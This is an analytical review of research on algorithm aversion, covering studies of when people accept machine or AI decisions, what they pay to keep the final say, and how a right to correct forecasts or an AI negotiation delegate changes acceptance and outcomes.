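People object most strongly when a machine makes a moral decision by itself. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for either a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions in new cars. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. For parole decisions, a committee averaged 3.42 and a computer 1.80.

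Bigman and Gray attribute the gap to how people perceive minds. Participants thought the machines had some ability to reason and plan but almost no ability to feel, and these perceptions statistically accounted for much of the gap. In one experiment, a computer with an expressive voice described itself as having emotions. Participants thought it was slightly more capable of feeling but were no more willing to let it decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that people also find a machine with apparent feelings unsettling.

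Some of their descriptions made the comparison unequal. The parole committee consisted of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, while the alternative was a government supercomputer. In an experiment about a risky operation on an injured child, participants read that the doctor had great emotional compassion and that the computer was "totally lacking" in it. This description very likely lowered the computer's rating.

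Bigman and Gray therefore removed the remarks about compassion and repeated one of these experiments, about a drone strike that missed its target and killed four children. The gap between the officer and the computer shrank only from 1.28 points to 1.12, so the wording cannot have been the main cause. When they also removed the remarks from the surgery story and gave it a happy ending, participants still rated the doctor higher, by 3.43 to 2.71.

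An imbalance in expertise is harder to remove by rewording a sentence. Logg and colleagues objected to earlier studies that compared an algorithm with a human expert such as a doctor. Nobody knows exactly how much weight one expert's opinion deserves, so a patient who follows the doctor instead of the algorithm has not necessarily made a mistake.

The gaps also don't show how participants felt about the human. In the failed drone strike, the officer averaged 2.97 in the original version and 2.77 in the repeat, so participants were not enthusiastic about leaving the decision to him either. Bigman and Gray define aversion as finding a machine's moral decisions less acceptable than a human's. By that definition, a person who thinks nobody should order such a strike counts as averse to machines if she objects to the computer slightly more than to the officer.

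The results changed when participants compared the doctor and the computer directly. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people which of the two should decide about the child's operation. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the doctor's rate was 75% and the computer's 95%, 72% chose the computer. But when other participants rated either the doctor or the computer alone, a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no reliable difference. They had all read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so those who rated the more successful computer could have compared it with a doctor, but people seem to have made that comparison only when asked to choose between the two.

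Even after seeing both records, 28% chose a doctor whose decisions turned out badly five times as often as the computer's. They were choosing for a fictional child and gained nothing from a good outcome, so they may choose differently for their own children.

Many people also want the algorithm involved without putting it in charge. When Bigman and Gray added the option of a doctor who receives the computer's recommendation, 64 of 100 participants chose it, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose the computer alone.

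### What the pooled experiments add

Experiments vary so much in task and design that a reader can find one to support almost any view. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and looked for what distinguished them. They argue that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans at the task and think personal treatment is unnecessary. Otherwise, they argue, people prefer the human.

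MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task called for personal treatment. People favored AI when it seemed capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, as in predicting sales or estimating the period of a painting. AI is also good at recommending films and diagnosing skin cancer, but those tasks seemed to call for personal treatment.

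Researchers report such preferences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Here a positive d means that people preferred the AI and a negative d that they preferred the human. When Qin and colleagues divided the tasks at the middle rating on each scale, the averages were:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Greater need for personal treatment |
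|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Suppose we pick at random one person who rated the AI and one who rated the human. If there were no preference, the AI would have the higher rating half of the time. Assuming that ratings follow a bell curve, it has the higher rating about 56% of the time at a d of +0.20, and about 31% at −0.70. The appreciation in the most favourable group is therefore slight. It is also unreliable. Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of new studies of such tasks would find a d between −0.26 and +0.66, so some tasks that meet both conditions will still produce aversion.

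The pattern held when they removed eight extreme results and when they kept only the more carefully conducted studies. They also tested whether people's preferences depend more on how emotional a task is than on whether it calls for personal treatment. Where AI seemed more capable, people were no more averse to it in emotional tasks than in unemotional ones. This counts against the rule that people reject algorithms wherever feelings are involved, but fits Castelo's explanation that people avoid algorithms for emotional tasks because they expect the algorithms to perform badly.

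The coders' ratings are the weak point, partly because they apply to a task as a whole, while people can see the same task differently. MIT Sloan gives the example of sorting job applications, which may seem impersonal to a recruiter but very personal to an applicant. The ratings also measure how capable AI seems, which may differ from how capable it is. Someone who rejects a good algorithm because she wrongly thinks it is bad fits the theory, but she has not knowingly refused a better algorithm. The analysis also includes no articles from after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot show how people feel about today's AI systems.

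Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21, a small preference for humans. On a seven-point scale where ratings typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, that is about a third of a point. In the random pairs described above, the human would have the higher rating 56% of the time. With the gap of 1.60 in Bigman and Gray's driving experiment, the human would have the higher rating 87% of the time, so a single famous experiment can be very misleading about the typical result.

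The average also hides differences between kinds of AI and between fields. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots and other AI with a body, and more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion has shrunk over two decades of experiments and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly in judgements of the AI's competence.

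Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, likewise found a small and decreasing reluctance in 287 results from over 119,000 people. The three analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Reluctance may have decreased because AI has improved and become familiar, but researchers may also have moved on to tasks that suit it better. The average of −0.21 also depends on which experiments researchers happened to run, and would be more negative if they had studied more robots and fewer forecasts.

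### Opinions and actions

In these averages, Li and colleagues count both a favourable belief about an AI system and a decision to use it as acceptance, as is common in such analyses. Pooling the two gives a larger sample, but it combines opinions that carry no financial risk with choices that have money at stake.

Zehnle and colleagues think much of the resistance is an artefact of how researchers study it, and they found smaller effects in studies closer to real conditions. If that holds generally, opinion studies exaggerate how often people will refuse an algorithm in practice. But Longoni and colleagues observed resistance in real choices about healthcare as well as hypothetical ones.

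Choosing an algorithm as an adviser can exaggerate acceptance in the same way, because the choice is a kind of stated preference. The 39 people who chose the algorithm to advise them on the man's weight then moved their estimates, on average, only 52% of the way towards its advice. The 13 who chose another participant moved theirs 41% of the way, but groups of this size could differ by that much by chance.

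*In Praise of Computation*, a study of choices between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, found that people were about equally divided at first. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number switched to it, but a significant number stayed with the human. Those who stayed may doubt what they read, or they may accept a worse result because they want a human to make the decision.

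## How much better must the result be before people give up the final say?

No single improvement is enough for everyone. People generally give up the final say over who invests their money if the forecast profit is 21% instead of 3%, but they probably won't give up the final say over who finds them a date for an accuracy of 95% instead of 75%. Some people pay to keep a choice that cannot improve their result, while others pay to avoid making it.

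### The delegation inequality

A person who cares about both the result and the final say should delegate when:

A − S > V

A is the expected result if the algorithm decides, and S is the expected result if the person keeps the final say. V is her control premium, the largest expected gain she would give up to keep the final say. All three must be in the same unit, such as euros.

Suppose a saver has €1,000 to invest for a year. If she lets an algorithm decide alone, she can expect to earn €60. If she keeps the final say, she will overrule some of its proposals and can expect €45, which is €15 less. She should delegate if her control premium is €10, but keep the final say if it is €20.

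S depends on how she uses the final say. If she approved every proposal, S would also be €60, and keeping the final say would take only some of her time. She loses money when she overrules good proposals and gains money when she catches bad ones. S already includes what she earns by catching mistakes, so V covers only her other reasons for wanting to decide. One of them may be enjoyment, since *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people wanted less automation where they feared it would reduce their personal fulfilment. She can also keep part of the final say. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), for example, examines the right to override a pricing algorithm.

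V can be negative. A saver who finds investment decisions a burden might have a V of −€5, and would delegate even to an algorithm that earned her €3 less than she could earn herself.

Her choice depends on what she believes about A and S, so it does not by itself reveal her control premium, V. If she wrongly thinks she would earn €58 with the final say, she expects to gain only €2 by delegating, and a V of €5 is enough to stop her. An observer who knew the true figures and assumed she did too would conclude that V was at least €15.

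How much better the result must be also depends on whether V is a fixed sum or a share of the amount at stake. If the saver invests €10,000 at the same rates, she gains €150 by delegating. She now delegates if her V is still €20, but she still refuses if her V is 2% of the investment, or €200. An experiment needs more than one level of stakes to distinguish these two cases.

### Profit against control

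In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) made people choose between a human and an algorithm that differed in benefit and control. They built on three experiments they had published in 2023, with 1,192 UK residents. They had preregistered all three, meaning they filed their plans in advance, but the hypotheses about benefit and control came out of the first experiment, so only the other two tested them as planned.

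In three experiments from 2023, each participant read about a single decision-maker, either an algorithm or a human expert. In two of the experiments, the decision-maker invested the participant's money at an expected return of 2% or 20%. In the third, it chose a date whose profile matched the participant's by 57% or 92%. Some participants had the final say and others did not. They then rated how much they accepted the decision, from 1 to 7.

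The table shows how much each factor changed the average rating. The percentages are eta squared, the share of all the variation in ratings that each factor accounts for.

| | First finance experiment | Second finance experiment | Dating experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instead of algorithm | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | +0.38 (1.3%) |
| High benefit instead of low | +0.64 (4.3%) | +0.49 (2.5%) | +1.14 (12.9%) |
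| Final say instead of none | +0.83 (7.2%) | +0.72 (5.3%) | +0.94 (8.3%) |

Participants also rated whether they would use the decision-maker. Who had the final say accounted for 5.0% to 8.3% of the variation in these ratings. Benefit accounted for 0.6% to 3.7%, though the 0.6% could be due to chance. Whether the decision-maker was human made a reliable difference only in the second finance experiment, where it accounted for 2.7% of the variation.

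In that experiment, people preferred the human to the algorithm by 5.07 to 4.29 when they had no final say, but hardly at all when they had it. The researchers tested 18 interactions of this kind and found only this one, about as many as chance would produce, so it is weak evidence that people mind losing control to a machine more than to a person.

The 2023 participants could rate both profit and control highly because they did not have to give up either. In 2025 Schaap and colleagues put the two in conflict. Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each offered a high or low benefit and either left the final say to the participant or took it, which makes 16 combinations. One participant might see an expert who offered advice and an estimated profit of 3%, next to an algorithm that would make the decision for her and offered an estimated profit of 21%. If she did not have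 the final say, the money would leave her bank account automatically. She marked her preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

The first experiment asked participants to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income. The second gave them £1 to invest, and those with the final say could press a button to buy or to abort and keep the pound. The third was about dating, with matches that were 75% or 95% accurate. The paper reports 841 participants in total, but the three samples it describes add up to 631.

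This table shows how many points an advantage moved the average preference towards the option that had it:

| | Finance, imagined | Finance, paid | Dating, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm offers the high benefit | 2.40 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Expert offers the high benefit | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.21 |
| Algorithm leaves the final say | 0.50 | no reliable effect | 1.70 |
| Expert leaves the final say | 0.67 | no reliable effect | 1.69 |

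In the imagined investments, participants' preference averaged 6.20 across all combinations of control when the algorithm offered 21% and the expert 3%. The paper does not report the average for each combination, but we can estimate it from the separate effects of profit and control. If people kept the final say only by choosing the expert, the preference should fall to about 5.6, still well on the algorithm's side of the midpoint. In the paid experiment it should be at least as high. Most people would therefore give up the final say for a profit seven times as large, but that is a very large gain, and we can infer little from it about smaller ones.

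In dating, having the final say mattered more to participants than accuracy. They averaged 5.55 when only the algorithm left them the final say, and 2.22 when only the expert did. If a 95% accurate algorithm made the final decision but a 75% accurate expert left it to participants, the same kind of estimate gives an average of about 3.5, slightly on the expert's side. This estimate is rougher because the effects of accuracy and control depended on each other in this experiment.

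Schaap and colleagues chose dating because success is harder to define there than in investment, and that may be why control mattered more. The smaller difference in benefit may also have contributed, since the better matchmaker was right only about a quarter more often, but it does not easily explain why the effect of control itself was about three times as large as in the imagined investments. Control may also be more useful in dating, because a person who looks at a proposed date may notice something the matchmaker missed, while few people can improve an expert's choice of shares by inspecting it. Part of the difference may therefore be in S, not V, in the inequality.

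The two sets of experiments produced different results for finance. Control mattered more than profit when participants rated one decision-maker, but far less when they compared two. A return of 2% or 20% is hard to judge on its own, but it is easy to see that 21% is more than 3%. Bigman and Gray's participants also took a computer's better success rate into account only when they chose directly between the computer and a doctor. People are therefore likely to give up the final say for a smaller improvement when they see both results side by side.

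Neither set of experiments showed much general dislike of algorithms. In the 2025 set, the average preference across all combinations was close to the midpoint in both finance experiments (3.75 and 4.09) and leaned slightly toward the human in dating (3.5). Schaap and colleagues propose dropping "algorithm aversion" as the name of a general phenomenon.

### Price, accuracy and speed

People often have no final say to give up. A bank or a court will decide their case, and at most they can choose whether a person or a program does it. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, put this choice to 3,971 Americans recruited online for 50 cents each. Respondents would not make the decision themselves either way, so the survey measures how much they value a human decision-maker, not a control premium.

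Each respondent imagined one of four decisions: who would win a coffee shop's gift card, whether she would get a bank loan, whether she could join a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or whether she had to pay a traffic fine. The survey randomly assigned her a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker. It described the error rate of each as high, low or unknown, and said whether the algorithm was faster or cheaper. In the traffic case, the fine was either $250 with both decision-makers, or $200 with the algorithm and $300 with the judge. She could then stay with her decision-maker or switch.

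When the error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human over the algorithm. The share was 60% when both had low error rates and 64% when both had high ones, so doubts about the algorithm's accuracy were not the only reason for preferring the human.

Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a summary by the same two researchers, reports that 61% of people chose the algorithm when it was cheaper or paid more, compared with 43% when it cost the same. Speed had a smaller effect, raising the share from 48% to 57%. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate option. Whether the decision-maker would see private information, such as a credit report, made no reliable difference.

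Some respondents accepted a high error rate for a lower price. Only 26% chose an algorithm with a high error rate over a human whose error rate was unknown, but 42% did when the algorithm was also cheaper. The stakes had less effect. Respondents chose the algorithm 56% of the time for the gift card, 50% for the clinical trial and 44% for the traffic fine. The bank loan, at 58%, did not fit this pattern.

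Bambauer and Risch conclude that price mattered more than accuracy or speed. But that ranking depends on the size of the differences they offered. The gift card was worth $15 from the algorithm and $5 from the human, and a difference of $1 would surely have persuaded fewer people.

The starting assignment affected people's choices about as much as price did. Of the respondents first assigned to an algorithm, 62% stayed with it, while 42% of those first assigned to a human switched to the algorithm. The difference is 20 percentage points, compared with 18 for the better price. Since the assignment was random, it gave people no reason to prefer either option, and those who respond to it so strongly are unlikely to have a fixed price in mind for a human decision-maker.

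### From imagined choices to real ones

Bambauer and Risch point out that their respondents gave up nothing when they chose, whereas someone who pays for a different decision-maker in real life cannot spend that money on anything else. Charging respondents part of their 50-cent fee would not have helped much, since a few cents are negligible and half the fee would matter too much.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that these choices are hypothetical. Schaap and colleagues cite Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), who compared survey experiments of this type with real behaviour, as evidence that such scenarios can reproduce real choices. They also cite a working paper by Logg and Schlund (2024), which attributes the conflict between findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation to the difference between hypothetical questions and real judgements.

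Two finance experiments partly test whether people make the same choices in an imagined investment as they do with real money. The effect of profit was nearly the same in both. The effect of control was small in the imagined version and disappeared when the money was real. That could mean that people overstate their wish for control when no real money is at stake.

The size of the sums may also explain the result. The imagined investment took a tenth of the participant's monthly income out of her bank account. The real one risked a pound she had just received, and the two forecast profits differed by 18 pence. A person may want to approve every transfer from her salary but not care who invests a pound for her. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of real money from the effect of small stakes. Schaap and colleagues also analysed participants' ratings of how strongly they preferred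 an option, which participants gave after making their choice.

Publicity about this research overstates the evidence. Radboud University quotes Schaap saying that people's objections to algorithms "suddenly fall away" in concrete situations. He was talking about the 2023 experiments, which used imaginary situations and found that people without the final say were less accepting every time.

Imagined choices are probably a fair guide to what makes an option more or less attractive, since people favoured an option more when it offered more profit, whether they were imagining the investment or really making it. But how much people would pay for control is hard to judge from imagined choices.

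### Paying to keep the decision

We can see how much better the result must be only when refusing the algorithm loses people money. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf created this situation by offering participants a menu of payments for ceding control to an algorithm. On some lines, ceding control cost more than relying on one's own assessment. Participants were more willing to use the algorithm on those lines when they had information about its performance, but they still used it less than they should have. Not knowing how good the algorithm is therefore explains only part of the refusal.

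People may keep the final say because they distrust machines or because they want to decide for themselves. To separate the two, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf offered each participant in their hiring and forecasting experiments both a human and an AI delegate. Participants used both too little, even when they knew that the delegates performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, the opposite of what we would expect if they merely distrusted machines.

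Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. Their result is evidence against distrust of AI as the main cause, but it is weaker evidence for a preference for control, because overconfidence would produce the same pattern. A participant who overrates her own forecasts will turn down any delegate, human or not. Telling her that the delegate is better should correct this, but she may think it is better only than other people.

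These participants kept control at a cost, while Schaap's paid investors hardly seemed to care about it. The difference may come from what each group stood to lose. Someone else chose the investment for Schaap's investors under either option, and the final say only let them approve or abort it. Participants in the menu experiments who delegated gave up the decision entirely, which may matter more to people than losing a veto.

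### When the delegate is a person

Economists measured control premiums between people before applying the idea to algorithms. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) studied people's desire to control their own earnings. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the value of decision rights in a task where the choice of project and effort affected several people. People can want such rights for reasons that include power over others and the belief that they will choose better.

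In *Choosing (not) to choose* (June 2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp removed the second reason almost entirely. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same while the top prize of the other changed, so the researchers could work out which top prize would make her like both equally. They then offered her a pair she should like equally and asked what she would pay to choose between them herself instead of letting someone else choose. In the delegation inequality, A and S were equal, so anything she paid reflected V.

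The 1,422 participants in the online experiments would pay 5% of the lottery's expected value on average. For a lottery worth €10, that is 50 cents. The average combines very different people:

| Attitude to choosing | Share of participants | Average payment for a lottery worth €10 |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | €1.40 |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | €0 |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | €0.90 |

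A participant who did not value the two lotteries in a pair equally would have an ordinary reason to choose for herself. Freundt and colleagues therefore looked separately at the half of the sample whose first ten choices were highly consistent and whose point of indifference they knew precisely. These people would still pay a premium of 5.6%, so imprecise measurement cannot explain it. A laboratory repetition with university students gave similar results.

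The premium fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of a person. People may therefore be paying partly to stop somebody else from choosing for them. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf likewise found that people delegate more readily to an AI than to a human. If this holds generally, premiums measured against human delegates overstate what people would pay to keep a decision from an algorithm. However, a coin has no skill, so the result may not carry over to an algorithm presented as the better decision-maker. Freundt and colleagues also warn that the preference may depend heavily on context, and choosing between two lotteries matters less to most people than choosing a career or a partner.

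### Error or preference?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey considered it a mistake to refuse the better algorithm, and for some of their participants that is hard to dispute. Those who bet on a stranger's forecasts instead of the model's had no final say to give up, and on average they lost money.

Refusing can be reasonable when the person does keep the decision. Freundt and colleagues show that many people value choosing for its own sake. If the saver knows that the final say costs her €15 and values it at €20, she isn't making a mistake by keeping it, although it would look like one to an economist who counted only her investment returns.

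But a preference for control cannot explain every refusal, because the cost is sometimes more than people seem willing to pay. In the share price experiment by Filiz and colleagues, students could expect to earn 35 cents a round with the algorithm and 25 cents with intuition, so making the forecast themselves cost them 10 cents, or 29% of what the algorithm would have earned. Participants in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues who were willing to pay for a choice would give up 14% on average. Yet the students still made about half of the forecasts themselves in the last rounds. Forecasting a share price may be more enjoyable than picking a lottery, and the sums were small, but the preference for control would have to be unusually strong to explain so many refusals. Many of the students probably still thought they could beat the algorithm.

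One way to find out is to tell the person what refusing would cost her and ask again. If the saver learns that refusing would earn her €45 instead of €58, and then delegates, her first refusal was an error by her own standards. The information in the menu experiments changed some participants' choices in this way. If she still refuses, she may value control that highly, or she may not believe the figure. Disbelief can be sensible, because any investor should worry about a fund that takes money out of her account without asking and forecasts a 21% return, particularly when the world's stock markets return around 10% on average.

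A second check is whether a person's choice stays the same when a detail that should not matter changes, such as which decision-maker the survey assigned them to. Many of Bambauer and Risch's respondents would have chosen differently if they had been assigned to the other one, so it makes little sense to ask which choice was their true preference. The assignment had less effect when the options differed clearly in accuracy. Of the people assigned to a human with a high error rate, 72% switched when the algorithm had a low one.

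Bambauer and Risch argue that society should hesitate to overrule people who trade accuracy for a lower price, because democratic states assume that people are the best judges of their own interests. The same argument applies to someone who gives up accuracy or profit to keep the final say. They limit the argument to choices that affect only the person who makes them. It therefore covers a saver who gives up some of her own returns to keep control, but not a doctor who overrules a more accurate algorithm because she likes to decide for herself, since that decision affects her patient.

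## Does a right to correct the algorithm win acceptance, and at what cost?

Many more people accept an algorithm if they can correct its output, even slightly. In forecasting experiments, small corrections reduced accuracy little or not at all, and the group as a whole did better because fewer people ignored the algorithm. Unlimited corrections reduced accuracy more. In a bargaining game, people who could edit or ignore an AI's proposals got no measurable benefit from them.

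### Correcting a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the right to correct in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (online 2016, print 2018). In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test. They saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used. The researchers told everyone that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

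One group of participants could use the model's forecasts freely. The others had to decide, before starting, whether to use the model or rely on their own forecasts for all 20 students.

| Right to change the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change by those who used it | Accuracy compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0 | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 4.7 percentiles | 0.56 better |
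| Any amount on 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 percentiles | 0.51 better |
| Any amount on every forecast | no choice | 8.2 percentiles | 0.67 better |

The last column shows how much smaller each group's errors were, in standard deviations, estimated from the test statistics in the paper. All three groups that could change the forecasts made significantly smaller errors and earned more than the first group, which could not. People in the first group were no worse at forecasting, but two-thirds of them had turned the model down.

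Participants knew that the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, but not what their own would be. Someone who refused the model may have expected to do better. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an algorithm they know is imperfect, which is not quite the same as one they know is better than they are.

### A little control is enough

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. The differences between the three limits could easily be due to chance.

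A change of 2 percentiles does very little for a forecast that is off by 17 percentiles, so people who chose the model under that limit probably didn't expect to fix its worst mistakes. On average, participants changed forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles when allowed 2, and by 5 when allowed 10. They seem to have wanted some part in the decision and to have been satisfied with a small one. The researchers did not test a limit below 2 percentiles, so they could not say how small the right can be before it stops mattering.

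People also want a part in the decision when the forecasts come from another person. In another experiment, some participants could choose an algorithm's forecasts and others could choose another person's. Allowing participants to change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%. The right to correct therefore probably works by giving people some control rather than by reducing distrust of algorithms. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's finding that people delegate too little to both humans and AI is consistent with this explanation.

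### After the algorithm has made mistakes

People who commit to an algorithm in advance might still abandon it when they see its errors, as many did in the 2015 experiments. To test this, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned each person a method: the model unchanged, the model with changes of up to 10 percentiles, or the model with changes of any size. Participants then learned how far off their forecasts were and chose a method for the second round.

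Among participants who had been able to change the forecasts, 30% now gave up that right and chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because participants who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so had no chance to discover how hard the task was. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also reports that only this group became significantly less satisfied and less confident once they knew their results.

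The second round gives the clearest figures on accuracy:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, with free changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that limited corrections helped or hurt. Unrestricted corrections made forecasts about 2 percentiles less accurate, a third of the model's advantage over unaided forecasts. Participants had chosen their own methods, so careless forecasters may be overrepresented in some rows. But in the first round, the researchers assigned methods at random, and unrestricted corrections again led to significantly larger errors than using the model's forecasts unchanged. The larger errors reduced participants' earnings by only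 about one cent each.

### Does the result hold up?

The right to correct the algorithm also increased acceptance on a different task, but the gain in accuracy is less reliable. In the earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 1,040 people faced the same choice with the airline task from the 2015 experiments. A right to overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts raised the share choosing it from 47% to 77%. Yet people given this right forecast no more accurately than those who could change nothing. Some who used the model changed its forecasts so much that they lost much of its advantage, and those who turned it down forecast unusually badly.

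In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. They told participants that the model was off by 80 bikes on average. Significantly more people chose the model when they could change each of its forecasts by up to 50 bikes. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used each fact, such as the temperature. They were only slightly more likely to choose it, a difference that could be due to chance, so explaining the model did not replace letting people correct it.

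In the same experiment, 67 of the 68 people who beat the model had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings when they see its output. Luck could also explain the result, because someone who starts from the model's forecasts and makes small random changes will beat it over 20 forecasts almost half the time, while someone forecasting alone is much less accurate to begin with.

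In *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, Cheng and Chouldechova replicated the original study, but they only partly confirmed its result and reported problems in reproducing it. They also tried giving people control at an earlier stage. Aversion fell when people could choose which algorithm to train, but not when they could change its inputs. Combining a choice of algorithm with a right to correct the forecasts reduced aversion no more than either alone.

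*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a much smaller effect. The researchers gave the student forecasting task to 292 people, who could choose to get each forecast from the model or another participant. The two sources were equally accurate, and the researchers told participants so. When participants had to submit the forecast unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. The right to change the forecast raised this by only 7 percentage points.

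The results probably differ because participants faced different choices. In the original experiments, they chose between the model and their own forecasts, over which they had complete control. A right to correct the model narrowed the difference in control between the two options. Sele and Chugunova's participants had the same amount of control whichever source they picked, so the right to correct gave them little reason to prefer the model.

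Their participants' changes also made the forecasts less accurate overall. People were least likely to change the forecasts that were furthest from the truth, and they changed those by smaller amounts. A forecast is very wrong when a student does unexpectedly well or badly, and participants could not recognise such students because they saw the same facts as the model and got no feedback.

### One AI as adviser, coach and delegate

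Forecasting experiments involve one person and one right answer. In a negotiation, a person's decisions also affect what other people can gain. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain et al., 2026) studied this with a three-player trading game. Each player holds chips in several colours. Each colour is worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knows what the chips are worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposes a swap, such as 7 red chips for 3 green, and the other two accept or decline. Everyone can gain if chips move to the players who value them most.

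The experiment had 243 participants in 81 groups. Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

- The adviser recommended an offer, or a reply to someone else's offer, which the player could change before submitting it.
- The coach commented on the player's own plan, and the player could ignore the comments.
- The delegate made the offer or reply itself, and the player could not change or veto it.

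All three used the same AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could act without help on any turn. In simulations, groups of only AI players had achieved 59.5% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of humans in an earlier study. The researchers didn't tell the players this, to avoid pushing them towards delegation, so players who refused the delegate were not knowingly refusing a better negotiator.

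After the three games, 44% of participants said they would prefer the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI. People who preferred the adviser often mentioned staying in control, while those who preferred the delegate liked having fewer decisions to make.

Groups did best with the delegate. Compared with the human groups from the earlier study, their share of the possible gain was 8.4 percentage points higher with the delegate, 2.6 higher with the coach and 0.6 higher with the adviser. Only the delegate's result was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the delegate had no effect, or 10% with the correction, so the evidence for a gain is only suggestive.

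Zhu and colleagues also report gains for individuals, and note that the estimates for the delegate are positive at every level of analysis. That agreement adds little, because the group estimate and the two individual estimates are versions of the same result. The average individual gain of 2.8 points is a third of the group's 8.4. Dividing 2.8 by the 64.6% of players who used the delegate for at least one offer gives the other individual estimate, 4.3.

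Another reason to suspect that 8.4 points is too high is that it would raise the human groups' 53.7% to 62.1%, more than the groups of AI players achieved. Yet participants used the delegate for only about half of their offers. A mixture of people and AI may do better than either alone, but chance or a difference between the two studies' participants could also have inflated the figure.

### What people did with good proposals

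Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter", meaning that people change or ignore good proposals before they can help. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 31% of the coach's users changed their offer after hearing its comments. When replying to offers, they stuck to their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

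The value of the accepted trades, however, suggests that editing explains only a small part of the difference. This table shows the average joint gain to the two players who traded:

| Help available in the game | Proposer used the AI | Proposer acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 3.29 | 3.11 |

Offers that players made with the adviser were nearly as valuable as the delegate's, even after all the editing. Offers that players made alone were worth much less in adviser games than in delegate games. Across both kinds of offer, the average trade was worth 2.94 in adviser games and 3.19 in delegate games. The adviser-game average would have risen only to 2.98 if offers made with the adviser had matched the delegate's, but to 3.16 if offers made alone had matched those in delegate games.

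Players used the adviser for 55% of their offers and the delegate for 49%. Adviser games had fewer accepted trades, 324 against 352, perhaps partly because some players overrode the adviser's recommended replies.

The main puzzle is therefore why people acting alone made better offers in delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder proposals raised the standard for everyone. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the human groups, and slightly more than those who did use it. If they are right, the delegate helped people who didn't use it, without leaving anyone worse off.

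But this estimate is also only suggestive, because it just misses statistical significance even before correction for multiple comparisons. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so good negotiators may have preferred to play alone and would have done well anyway. The adviser games give this explanation some support. They had almost exactly as many accepted AI-assisted trades as the delegate games, of similar value, yet players without assistance did no better there than in the human groups.

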